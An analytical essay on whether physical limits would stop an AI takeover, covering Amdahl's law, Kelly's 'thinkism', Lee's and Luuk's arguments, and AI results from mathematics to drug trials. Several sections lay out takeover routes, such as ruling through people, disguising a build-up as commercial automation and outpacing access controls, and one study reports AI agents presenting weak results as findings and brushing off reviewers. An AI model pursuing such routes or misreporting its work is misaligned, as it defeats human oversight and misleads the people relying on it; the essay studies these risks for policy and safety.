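# Would the physical world stop an AI takeover? The bottleneck objections and their record

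## What does it mean to say that the physical world limits AI?

An AI system is software that runs on chips in data centres, and it affects anything outside them only through the machines, networks and people connected to it. Many sceptics about the dangers of AI start from that fact. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI may out-think humans, but argue that it would still lack the laboratories, hands, factories and power plants it would need to take control of the world. This is a bottleneck objection, the claim that some scarce physical input, such as laboratory time or robots, would prevent or delay what an AI could otherwise do.

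The two sides of this debate often mean different things by "take control", "superintelligence" and "limit", so the definitions matter more than usual.

### Takeover, and how able the AI is

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three conditions people might then face. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whatever daily life is like. Disenfranchisement, which could happen without anyone dying, comes closest to takeover as defined here.

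How much physical capacity an AI would need for a takeover depends on whether it killed everyone or ruled through people. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who keep its power stations running, so it would soon stop working unless it had machines to replace them. One that ruled through people could rely on their labor instead. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, argued in a January 2026 essay that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while depending on humans for key physical tasks. Proof that AI cannot maintain a power grid would therefore be strong evidence against extinction in the near term, but much weaker evidence against takeover.

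Human-level AI is AI about as able as skilled people at mental work, though it may be faster and run in many copies. The definition deliberately leaves out physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI) as AI with at least the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten areas, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, but omits motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, objects to excluding physical tasks. It treats the exclusion as a value judgement about which work counts, and points out that physical tasks look no harder to specify than mental ones.

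Superintelligence is AI far more able than the best human experts, or large organisations of them, at nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as the point where the AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, and treats merely equalling the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as an earlier milestone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares superintelligence with large human organisations instead. It adds that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and that the form and scale of AI's interfaces with the world will matter greatly, though it leaves forecasts about robotics to others.

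All of these definitions of ability measure thought, so a system could meet any of them and still be unable to open a door. Nobody can settle the dispute by saying that a superintelligence would find a way by definition, because whether enough thinking can obtain the hands and factories it lacks is a question of fact.

### Four things an AI may lack

Physical access is the ability to cause and observe events in the material world through machines, laboratories or people. A sceptic who says that AI lacks it may mean a shortage of experiments, hands, industrial infrastructure or human labour.

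Experiments supply facts that nobody yet knows, and the obstacle to running them is often time. For *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. Another had set out to observe the effect of an intervention after three months. A more intelligent scientist might choose a different question, but could not get the three-month result in a week.

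Hands are whatever can handle objects with precision. In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about what today's robots are missing. Lee stressed the human hand's many touch sensors and fine movements. He said robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra leaned towards thinking that robots' brains are worse than their bodies. If she is right, better AI alone would ease the shortage of hands, using robots that factories already make, whereas if Lee is right, someone has to invent better hardware first.

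Infrastructure is a matter of quantity, because even perfect robots could not make up an economy if there were only ten of them. Cotra's essay traces the supply chain for AI chips: mines for high-purity quartz, plants that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, lithography machines that etch the wafers, buildings to house the finished chips and power sources to run them. An AI that understood every step would still have to own this chain, build it or persuade its owners to keep it going.

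Another limit is human labour, which includes a good deal of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Lee imagined that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep one particular machine from failing.

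One kind of access can often substitute for another, so a sceptic must establish more than a single shortage. An AI without hands can order tests from a laboratory that takes paid work. Lee granted that AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do, but he doubted that people would put up with it. Labour does differ from inputs such as lithography machines, because workers can refuse or report what someone has asked them to do.

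### Prevention, delay and exposure

As an invented example, suppose an AI could seize control of a country only by commanding 100,000 robots that need no human to repair them.

One sceptic says that the robots will never exist, perhaps because no one can make a mechanical hand that lasts, at any price. On this view the physical world *prevents* the takeover. A single durable hand coming off a production line would badly damage this claim.

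Another sceptic expects the robots to arrive slowly. If factories can make only 10,000 a year, the plan takes ten years, however fast the AI thinks. Here the physical world *delays* the takeover. This claim is weaker than saying the physical world prevents a takeover, and much easier to defend. Ten years would help a great deal, but only if people used them to make AI safe or to build defences.

A third position is that the robots could be ready within a year, but the physical world would still make the attempt *visible in time to be stopped*. A plant of that size would use a lot of electricity, order motors by the million and bring in heavy lorry traffic, so people would notice and cut the power. For this to work, people have to see the build-up, recognise what it is for, and be both able and willing to act. Recognising its purpose may be the step most likely to fail. Cotra expects AI companies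 and chipmakers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work, because automation will be faster and cheaper. In that world, people would see 100,000 new robots but take them for ordinary commercial growth.

Debaters switch between these positions without saying so, usually from prevention to delay when challenged. Evidence can refute the first sceptic without weakening the other two. For example, a factory that makes excellent robots very slowly weakens the claim of prevention but supports the claim of delay.

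### What a testable objection has to specify

The claim that "AI can't do anything in the real world" is hard to test, because its defenders can always say that what AI has just done was not what they meant. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found similar vagueness among people who expect AI to transform everything within a year or two. It argued that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build, although a nuclear weapon is plainly harder to make than an axe. Epoch proposed choosing one technology and defining it concretely, then estimating the time or resources needed to build it under stated assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.

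A bottleneck objection should likewise specify the task, the AI's level of ability, the scarce input and a date. One example would be that until the end of 2030, AI equal to the top human experts will be unable to run an existing chip factory for a month with fewer than 100 people on site, because robots will not be able to service the machines. By January 2031, it should be possible to find out whether this is true.

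Leaving out each of the four parts causes a different problem. Without a stated level of ability, people will cite the failures of current systems as evidence about superintelligence. Without a named input, they cannot tell whether the objection came true for the reason given. For example, if a chip factory keeps its human workers because regulators require it, that is not evidence about what robot hands can do. Without a date, people can answer any amount of progress with "not yet". Cotra and Lee did better than most by putting years on their rival forecasts of when AI could keep itself running without human workers, and each described what would change their mind. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

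Some people reply that no one can specify what a superintelligence would do, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI responds by setting a lower bound on what it could do. It considers a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. If they could build some technology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could too. Their failure to build it would show where to look for a disagreement, but not whether something smarter would also fail.

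### Amdahl's law

The most common argument that the physical world would delay AI rests on a formula, which a shopping trip can illustrate. Someone spends three hours buying groceries, two travelling on horseback and one choosing items in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, so the whole trip takes an hour and twelve minutes and is two and a half times faster. No car could make it more than three times faster, because choosing the items still takes an hour. The example comes from people who think superintelligence would probably win anyway, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

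Engineers know the principle as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against machines built from many processors working side by side. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed went on managing data. This work seemed to have to happen in sequence, so extra processors could not speed it up. His paper contains no equation, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the argument out in the form people now use.

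Applied to an AI's project, the derivation takes three lines. Let the whole project last one unit of time at human speed. A share *s* of that time is physical waiting, for cells to grow or concrete to set, and the remaining share, 1 − *s*, is thinking. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and the waiting does not change, the project now lasts *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

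speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 1,000, the new duration is 0.3 + 0.0007, or 0.3007, of the original, and the speed-up is only about 3.3. A ten-year programme would take about three years. Making the AI a million times faster instead of a thousand hardly changes the speed-up, because it can never exceed 1/*s*.

| Share of time spent waiting (*s*) | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling (1/*s*) |
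|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The overall speed-up depends almost entirely on *s*. Commercial aviation is near the top of the table in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy 2025), which guessed that AI could address perhaps 30 per cent of what holds the industry back. The rest is prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulators, production lines and the replacement of fleets. On that guess, even perfect AI would speed up the industry's progress by a factor of only about 1.4. Duraisamy called the analysis simplistic.

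Biomedicine has slightly better numbers. The eight researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues reported that mental tasks took up 73 per cent of project time, which puts *s* near 0.3. The same team worked through an example of a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of laboratory work. Making the thinking 100 times faster cut the total to 12.2 months, a threefold gain. To reach a tenfold gain, they also had to assume that robots would do most of the laboratory work 25 times faster, and seven of the eight researchers thought the assumed speed-up for carrying out experiments was too high. Even with that speed-up, three of the remaining 3.6 months were spent waiting for biological processes.

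That 73 per cent includes ethics approval and publication, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people. In one study that the team cites, peer review took 17 weeks, though reviewers spent only about six hours per review in each round. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes a similar point about legal agreements between universities, recruitment and visas, and concludes that AI currently improves almost none of these processes. Lawful research has to wait for them, just as it has to wait for cells to grow. An AI working secretly towards a takeover would not submit to a journal, though. Estimates of *s* from ordinary research may therefore mislead in either direction, because faster thinking does not shorten the wait for ethics approval, but a covert project might skip that wait altogether.

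Amdahl's law cannot show that physical limits would prevent an AI from finishing a project, either. At *k* = 1 the project takes as long as it takes people, and at any higher value it takes less time. A sceptic who relies on the law therefore accepts that the AI would finish, and sooner than humans would. The law also describes the length of only one project and does not limit how many an AI could run at once if it had enough laboratories.

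Gustafson disputed the assumption that the project stays the same size. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three programs that were 0.4 to 0.8 per cent sequential on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. They obtained 1,016 to 1,021, because they gave the larger machine larger problems, as its users would in practice, and the sequential part did not grow with them. The same reasoning applies to AI. If an AI spends 30 per cent of a year waiting and 70 per cent thinking at 1,000 times human speed, it does about 700 years of human thinking in that year. The waiting is no shorter, but the AI does far more thinking around each experiment, and the formula does not measure what the extra thinking is worth.

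The other assumption is that *s* stays fixed while *k* rises. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between sequential and parallel work among the premises that no longer describe modern computers, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a fast enough thinker would find ways to wait less. Amdahl observed the fixed share in the machines of his time, where the housekeeping fraction had been "very nearly constant for about ten years". He thought designers of a special-purpose system might halve it, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable.

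## Why do sceptics think physical limits would stop an AI takeover?

Amdahl's law shows how much physical waiting slows a project, but it takes for granted that the project involves waiting. Sceptics still have to explain why a takeover would involve any, and why an AI could not simply wait until it had what it needed. They have offered their reasons piecemeal since at least 2008. Put together, these come to four premises:

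1. An AI can take over only if it has physical power, such as weapons, factories, energy supplies and a workforce.
2. Physical power depends on inputs that are scarce or slow to produce.
3. People control those inputs.
4. People would notice an AI gathering them, and would refuse to help or would stop it.

Only the second premise is about the physical world. The third and fourth are about what people own, what they see and what they are willing to do. The second premise alone usually establishes only a delay, because an AI that nobody interferes with can wait for its factories to be built. To conclude that the attempt would fail, a sceptic normally also has to assume that people would intervene during the wait.

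### Does a takeover need physical power?

Lee, the journalist who later debated Cotra, has argued for more than a decade that an AI takeover is unlikely. In August 2014 he responded to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in Vox with five reasons not to expect a future ruled by machines. The first, according to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), was that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power. In a later essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee emphasised that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and raw materials, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could even repair an overhead power line or replace a failing server.

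In the comments on that essay, readers debated the European conquest of North America, which people worried about AI sometimes cite as an example of a more capable group overrunning a less capable one. One reader replied that the Europeans were no smarter than the people they met. Apart from the diseases they carried, the reader argued, their advantage was the cannons and muskets they had brought, and without those they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. If so, the conquest supports the first premise, because it was decided by equipment rather than intelligence.

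The premise is close to a truism if physical power includes other people's obedience, but doubtful if the AI must have machines of its own. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, points to leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state. They did enormous harm with little understanding of economics or engineering, because they commanded budgets, personnel and police. An AI with similar authority would have physical power without making or buying anything.

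The stronger reading would be wrong if an AI could gain lasting control without any new hardware. This might happen if governments and companies handed over control themselves. Lee accepted this possibility in the same discussion, calling it "totally plausible" that people who put AI in charge of everything would be in trouble if it turned against them. He concluded that people should keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure.

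### Thinkism, and why inputs might be slow

The best-known defence of the second premise comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. In his essay *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he coined "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly was attacking the Singularity, the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would design still smarter ones and quickly solve every technical problem. He quoted a scenario in which such an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how to design artificial proteins, and e-mails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly himself predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman AI appeared.

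Kelly's reason was that the necessary data do not exist yet. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the scientific literature, because the experiments that would decide between the rival explanations have not been done, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he extended the argument to takeover. He added that a simulated cell can run faster than a real one only by leaving something out, so researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which takes as long as the real cells do.

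The scenario Kelly mocked does include experiments of a sort, since the AI waits two days for laboratories to make the proteins, but it assumes that the first batch works. Kelly and his opponents therefore disagree about how many trials a new technology needs, and knowing that science needs experiments does not settle the number. His main example, ending death, is also unusually hard. It would require an understanding of the human body that nobody has, whereas many ways of doing harm rely on things people already know how to make.

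Kelly sometimes used the same name for a different claim. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* he listed imagination, perseverance and intuition among the things problem-solving needs besides intelligence, and suggested that humans could supply them. These are mental qualities, so a superintelligence as defined here would presumably have them or some substitute. An AI that lacked them would be less able than people feared, but not because of physical limits.

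Other critics of takeover stories point out that even technology whose science is well understood takes years to produce. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. On this view, a nanofactory, which nobody has built, would also take years, however clever its designer. Those who expect a takeover compare the AI to speedrunners, who race through a video game. Without cheating, speedrunners finish far sooner than a good ordinary player because they know which moves they need. They say the F-35's fifteen years included a lot of time that engineers spent learning what would work. They add that an AI could choose among many technologies and would need only one that was quick to produce.

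The second premise would fail if an AI could take over with existing knowledge and equipment, or if it got new physical technologies working in very few trials. The premise is strongest against plans that need new science, and gives almost no reason to doubt a plan to seize what already exists.

### A model of slow discovery

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tried to make the argument mathematical. He distinguishes three things that people tend to run together when they call an AI powerful. *Intelligence* (I) is skill at choosing which hypothesis to test. *Knowledge* (K) is what the AI can look up without running experiments or breaking into anything. *Control* (C) is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and writes

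impact = IKC + KC + C

The first term is discovery, the second is following known procedures, and the third is the effect of authority alone. If I is 0.5, K is 0.2 and C is 0.1, the impact is 0.13. Doubling intelligence raises it only to 0.14, while doubling control raises it to 0.26. Luuk therefore wants governments to limit what AI systems can do and know before limiting their intelligence. However, these results depend on the form of the equation, in which control appears in every term and an intelligent system has no way to gain more of it. Luuk presents the equation as a bookkeeping device, not as a measured law.

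He then models discovery as a search. With probability β, an agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is β + (1 − β)*r*. The time it waits for its next success is inversely proportional to that chance, so a more intelligent agent is faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of

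[β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*]

For a superintelligent agent with β₁ = 0.9, an ordinary agent with β₂ = 0.1 and one productive hypothesis in twenty, the factor is 0.905/0.145, or about 6. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the factor rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

To test the formula, Luuk simulated agents searching among 100 true hypotheses and 900 false ones. The agents started with knowledge of ten of the true ones and could test some of the rest only after confirming others. A test took 1 unit of time in a digital world and 100 in a physical one. In some runs he put gates, meaning compulsory waits for authorisation, on the ten hypotheses that unlocked the most others. The table gives the average time agents took to make every gain available to them.

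| Simulated world | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

These results cannot show how fast a real superintelligence would be. The ceiling of 9 comes from setting the two agents at 0.9 and 0.1. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one that chose almost entirely at random, the ceiling was 1,000 and the ratio in the ungated physical world was 82. The physical world is roughly a hundred times slower in the simulation mainly because he made each test there a hundred times longer. He calls this fixed testing time the model's strongest assumption and acknowledges that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, an effect the simulation leaves out.

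In the digital world, the gates slowed the superintelligent agent nearly fivefold and the ordinary agent only 1.6-fold. Luuk concludes that authorisation delays slow the most capable systems most, which is true of the ratios. But the gates added more time for the ordinary agent (56 units) than for the superintelligent agent (41 units), which still finished well ahead.

A more durable point is that an AI could be vastly better than human scientists at a hard problem and still need years to solve it. In a pair of easier simulated worlds, adding duds raised the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from 1.8-fold to 7.5-fold, but its own time hardly changed, going from 12 units to 13. The advantage grew because the ordinary agent's time rose from 22 units to 98. For a takeover, the time an AI needs matters more than its advantage over people, because that is the time people would have to respond.

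Luuk argues that Archimedes, though as brilliant as anyone since, could not have discovered relativity without the observations and mathematics of the next two thousand years. An AI built today would start with that knowledge, so the example shows only that some discoveries are out of reach from a given starting point. To show that a takeover is also out of reach, a sceptic would have to name the knowledge that is missing. Luuk accepts that if existing knowledge is enough, the obstacle is control rather than discovery.

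### Would people keep control, and would they notice?

Lee made the fullest case for the third and fourth premises in reply to a reader who brought up an essay by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, which suggested that AIs might "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next.

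To build a factory for killer robots, an AI would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The skilled workers it hired would realise what they were making, and some would report it. If it moved to a remote Pacific island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops might produce plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee concluded that anyone other than a state who tried to build a top-tier military would be "noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat". Sceptics add that governments can freeze an AI's money and blockade any territory it holds, and that an AI working through a human front man would depend on that person's loyalty.

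The argument is persuasive about an outsider that sets out to build an army, but it is weaker if the build-up looks like the commercial automation that Cotra expects. An AI also would not always be an outsider. Another reader pointed out that an AI in command of an Amazon warehouse could send goods wherever it chose, since the staff already follow the system's packing instructions. A reply under the essay said it was hard to see how this could lead to taking over the world. That may well be right, but it defends only the first premise. The reader's example still counts against the third, because nobody in the warehouse would be exercising much control.

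People might also keep control of the AI itself. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, Kelly expects people to reprogram any AI whose performance they are unhappy with. That would work only if they noticed the fault and the system could still be corrected.

Luuk's version depends less on people staying alert. He would require approvals from several people, physical keys and identity checks through a separate channel, so that no single person could hand over control of a critical system. An AI that deceived one employee would then gain little. He concedes that these safeguards do not help where an AI can bypass them and act at once, as it might with financial transfers at machine speed. He adds that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence was bound to find, controlling access would be futile and the only protection left would be alignment, or giving AI goals that are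 safe for people. But he denies that superintelligence would necessarily make access controls futile, because the AI would still need the information and access to exploit a flaw before defenders reacted.

An audit could refute the third premise if it found that AI systems already control, without human sign-off, enough industry, weapons or money for a takeover. The fourth is harder to test in advance. The strongest evidence against it would be cases where people saw an AI gathering resources it should not have had and let it continue because stopping it was expensive.

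### Similar arguments, different claims

Physical limits are a minority theme among people who are optimistic about AI. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They sorted the optimists' reasoning about existential risk into 38 mechanisms, covering 101 chains of argument. Only five mechanisms, with six chains in total, rest mainly on physical or infrastructural limits. More chains rest on the claims that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (ten) or that the real danger is human misuse (eight). Another six rest on the claim that AI lacks the evolved drives that make humans seek dominance. The counts depend on whom the host invited and what he asked, so they are a poor guide to wider opinion, and they don't measure whether the arguments are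 sound.

Koçak and colleagues also looked at where opposing arguments diverge. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were over causes, 26 per cent over forecasts and 19 per cent over facts. The dispute about thinkism fits this pattern, since both sides know that cells grow slowly but disagree over how much of that slow growth a takeover would require.

Even the few arguments from physical limits would establish quite different things if they were sound:

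| Argument | Premises it uses | What it would show | A takeover it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, in The Technium: experiments take calendar time | 2 | Delay | One that takes several years or uses existing technology |
| Lee, in Understanding AI: people would notice an army in the making | 1 to 4 | Exposure in time to stop it | One in which people had already put AI in charge |
| Luuk: discovery is slow and gates can block control | 2 to 4 | Delay beyond a couple of weeks | A slower one, or a fast one by purely digital means |
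| One guest in Koçak and colleagues: Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway AI | 2 | Prevention | One that needs only existing industry |
| Two guests: computing infrastructure takes years to build | 2 and 4 | Delay, with time to respond | One in which people waste the time |
| One guest: AI would die out without human infrastructure | 2 and 3 | Survival of some humans | One in which AI rules through people |

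The last guest argues only that the species would survive, even if civilisation collapsed. Luuk also claims less than he may seem to. He counts a takeover as fast if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, so his argument about experiments is consistent with a takeover that lasts two years. Kelly told readers in 2008 that they could relax, but his premises support only the claim that discoveries would not be instant. He granted that AI would speed up science, and in the later essay he put the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero.

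Kelly, Lee and Luuk also draw different practical conclusions. Kelly thought the risk too remote to guide policy, though he supported work on making AI friendly. Lee wants people to keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure. Luuk wants governments to require audits of what AI systems connected to infrastructure can do, and wants developers to limit models to giving advice unless someone has explicitly approved more. Lee's and Luuk's proposals would be pointless if human control were already secure. Following them would also be expensive, as one of Lee's readers objected, because keeping AI out of the physical economy means giving up much of what it could produce. Luuk likewise expects commercial pressure to work against his proposals, because companies gain by giving AI systems more access and removing approvals that slow them down.

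## Is physical access what separates AI's strong fields from its weak ones?

AI's results broadly get worse in fields that depend more on the physical world, as we would expect if its main handicap were a lack of physical access. It has done best in mathematics and least to speed up trials on patients. But these two fields also differ in how quickly and cheaply anyone can check an answer, and that difference explains failures that a lack of physical access cannot.

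### From proofs to patients

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

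Theoretical physics is about matter, but much of the work is calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts, who were asked for problems whose answers were easy to verify and hard to guess. A typical problem uses known methods to extend a known result, and would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own scripts, gave the right final answer to 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. Without the web, it got 46 right. In several cases, the graders first marked Astra wrong, and the experts then found the mistake in their own solutions.

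Marking only the final answer may overstate a model's ability. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also marked the intermediate steps, using problems that changed the assumptions of published work. Without reference material, the five models tested solved between 19 and 74 per cent of the problems. Tools helped four of them complete more, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. Bad marking can also hide ability. When experts re-marked models' answers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they found broken evaluations and few remaining errors on leading benchmarks.

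Diagnosis involves the body more directly, although the best recent evidence comes from simulated patients. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians, who worked through the same cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. Its lead was smaller on more typical emergency cases, with 80 per cent right against 47 per cent.

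In a simulation, people have already done the physical work, such as drawing blood. Real hospitals also differ from test conditions in ways that developers do not foresee. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes an older tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. MAI-DxO is far more capable and may not fail in the same way, but the older tool's failure is a reason to test it on real patients.

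Drug development is at the material end of the scale. On 9 September 2026, the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine had found with AI. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Faster thinking cannot shorten the months of treatment needed to see how patients' lungs respond.

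Recruitment and regulators also take up part of the three to four years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan complain in their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that people who correctly identify clinical trials as the bottleneck often treat that as the end of the conversation. The three writers want to know whether drug testing could be made faster, and what stops researchers from doing more of it in simulation.

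### Other explanations for the same pattern

The need for physical access grows as we move from mathematical proofs to patient care. But answers also get harder to check, records of the work scarcer, feedback slower and equipment clumsier. The ranking of fields alone cannot show which of these differences holds AI back.

Checking matters because developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. This requires an automatic score, which Lean provides for proofs and test programs provide for software. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the method is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a scientific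 research direction.

A second possibility is that more training text was available for some fields than for others. Chandra and colleagues conclude from the scores without web access that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Nobody has written down a skilled technician's hand movements in similar detail.

Slow feedback is a separate problem from unclear feedback. A large drug trial gives a fairly definite result, but it takes so long that no developer could train a model on thousands of them. Equipment also differs between fields. A driverless car uses steering and brakes that engineers perfected long ago, while robots that handle objects still depend on hands that Lee considers inadequate.

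Understanding AI has also pointed out that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. Researchers therefore know much more about how AI performs on easily checked work, in every field, than on work that is hard to check.

### Desk work that is hard to check

Open-ended AI research is a useful test because it needs only computers, but no program can mark the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, marked the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

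The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

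A lack of physical access cannot explain this, and neither can a shortage of material to learn from, since machine-learning researchers put many papers and programs online. The difficulty of checking research is a better explanation, although the agents did get quick and fairly accurate feedback. They had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. The problem plausibly starts earlier, in training, because developers have no automatic score for good research and so have had no easy way to teach models what to do when a reviewer says that the whole design is wrong.

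Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew they were marking an AI's writing. The models are also no longer current. The main runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one run. But newer tests have had similar results. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

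In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose their own questions, and two other AI models reviewed the five resulting papers. The reviewers' marks out of five averaged 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Neither reviewer clearly recommended any of the papers for a conference's main track. These marks deserve less weight than those of human experts, because AI reviewers may lack the same judgement that the agents lack.

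Physicists describe something similar. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite calculating as well as world experts. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at finding an easier one that is just as interesting. The team could not quantify these impressions and acknowledged that other researchers' experiences might differ.

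How easily people can check the work does not explain everything, though. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports internal OpenAI figures showing that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. All of this work is digital, and software is usually among the easier things to test. Some of the gap may reflect how hard the inference code is.

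### Physical work that is easy to check

The opposite case is an automated assay, in which machines mix many samples and measure, for example, how strongly each one blocks a protein. The work is entirely physical, but every sample yields a number within hours or days. AI should struggle here if lack of physical access is its decisive handicap, but if quick checking is what matters, it should do well once someone has connected it to the machines or agreed to run the tests for it.

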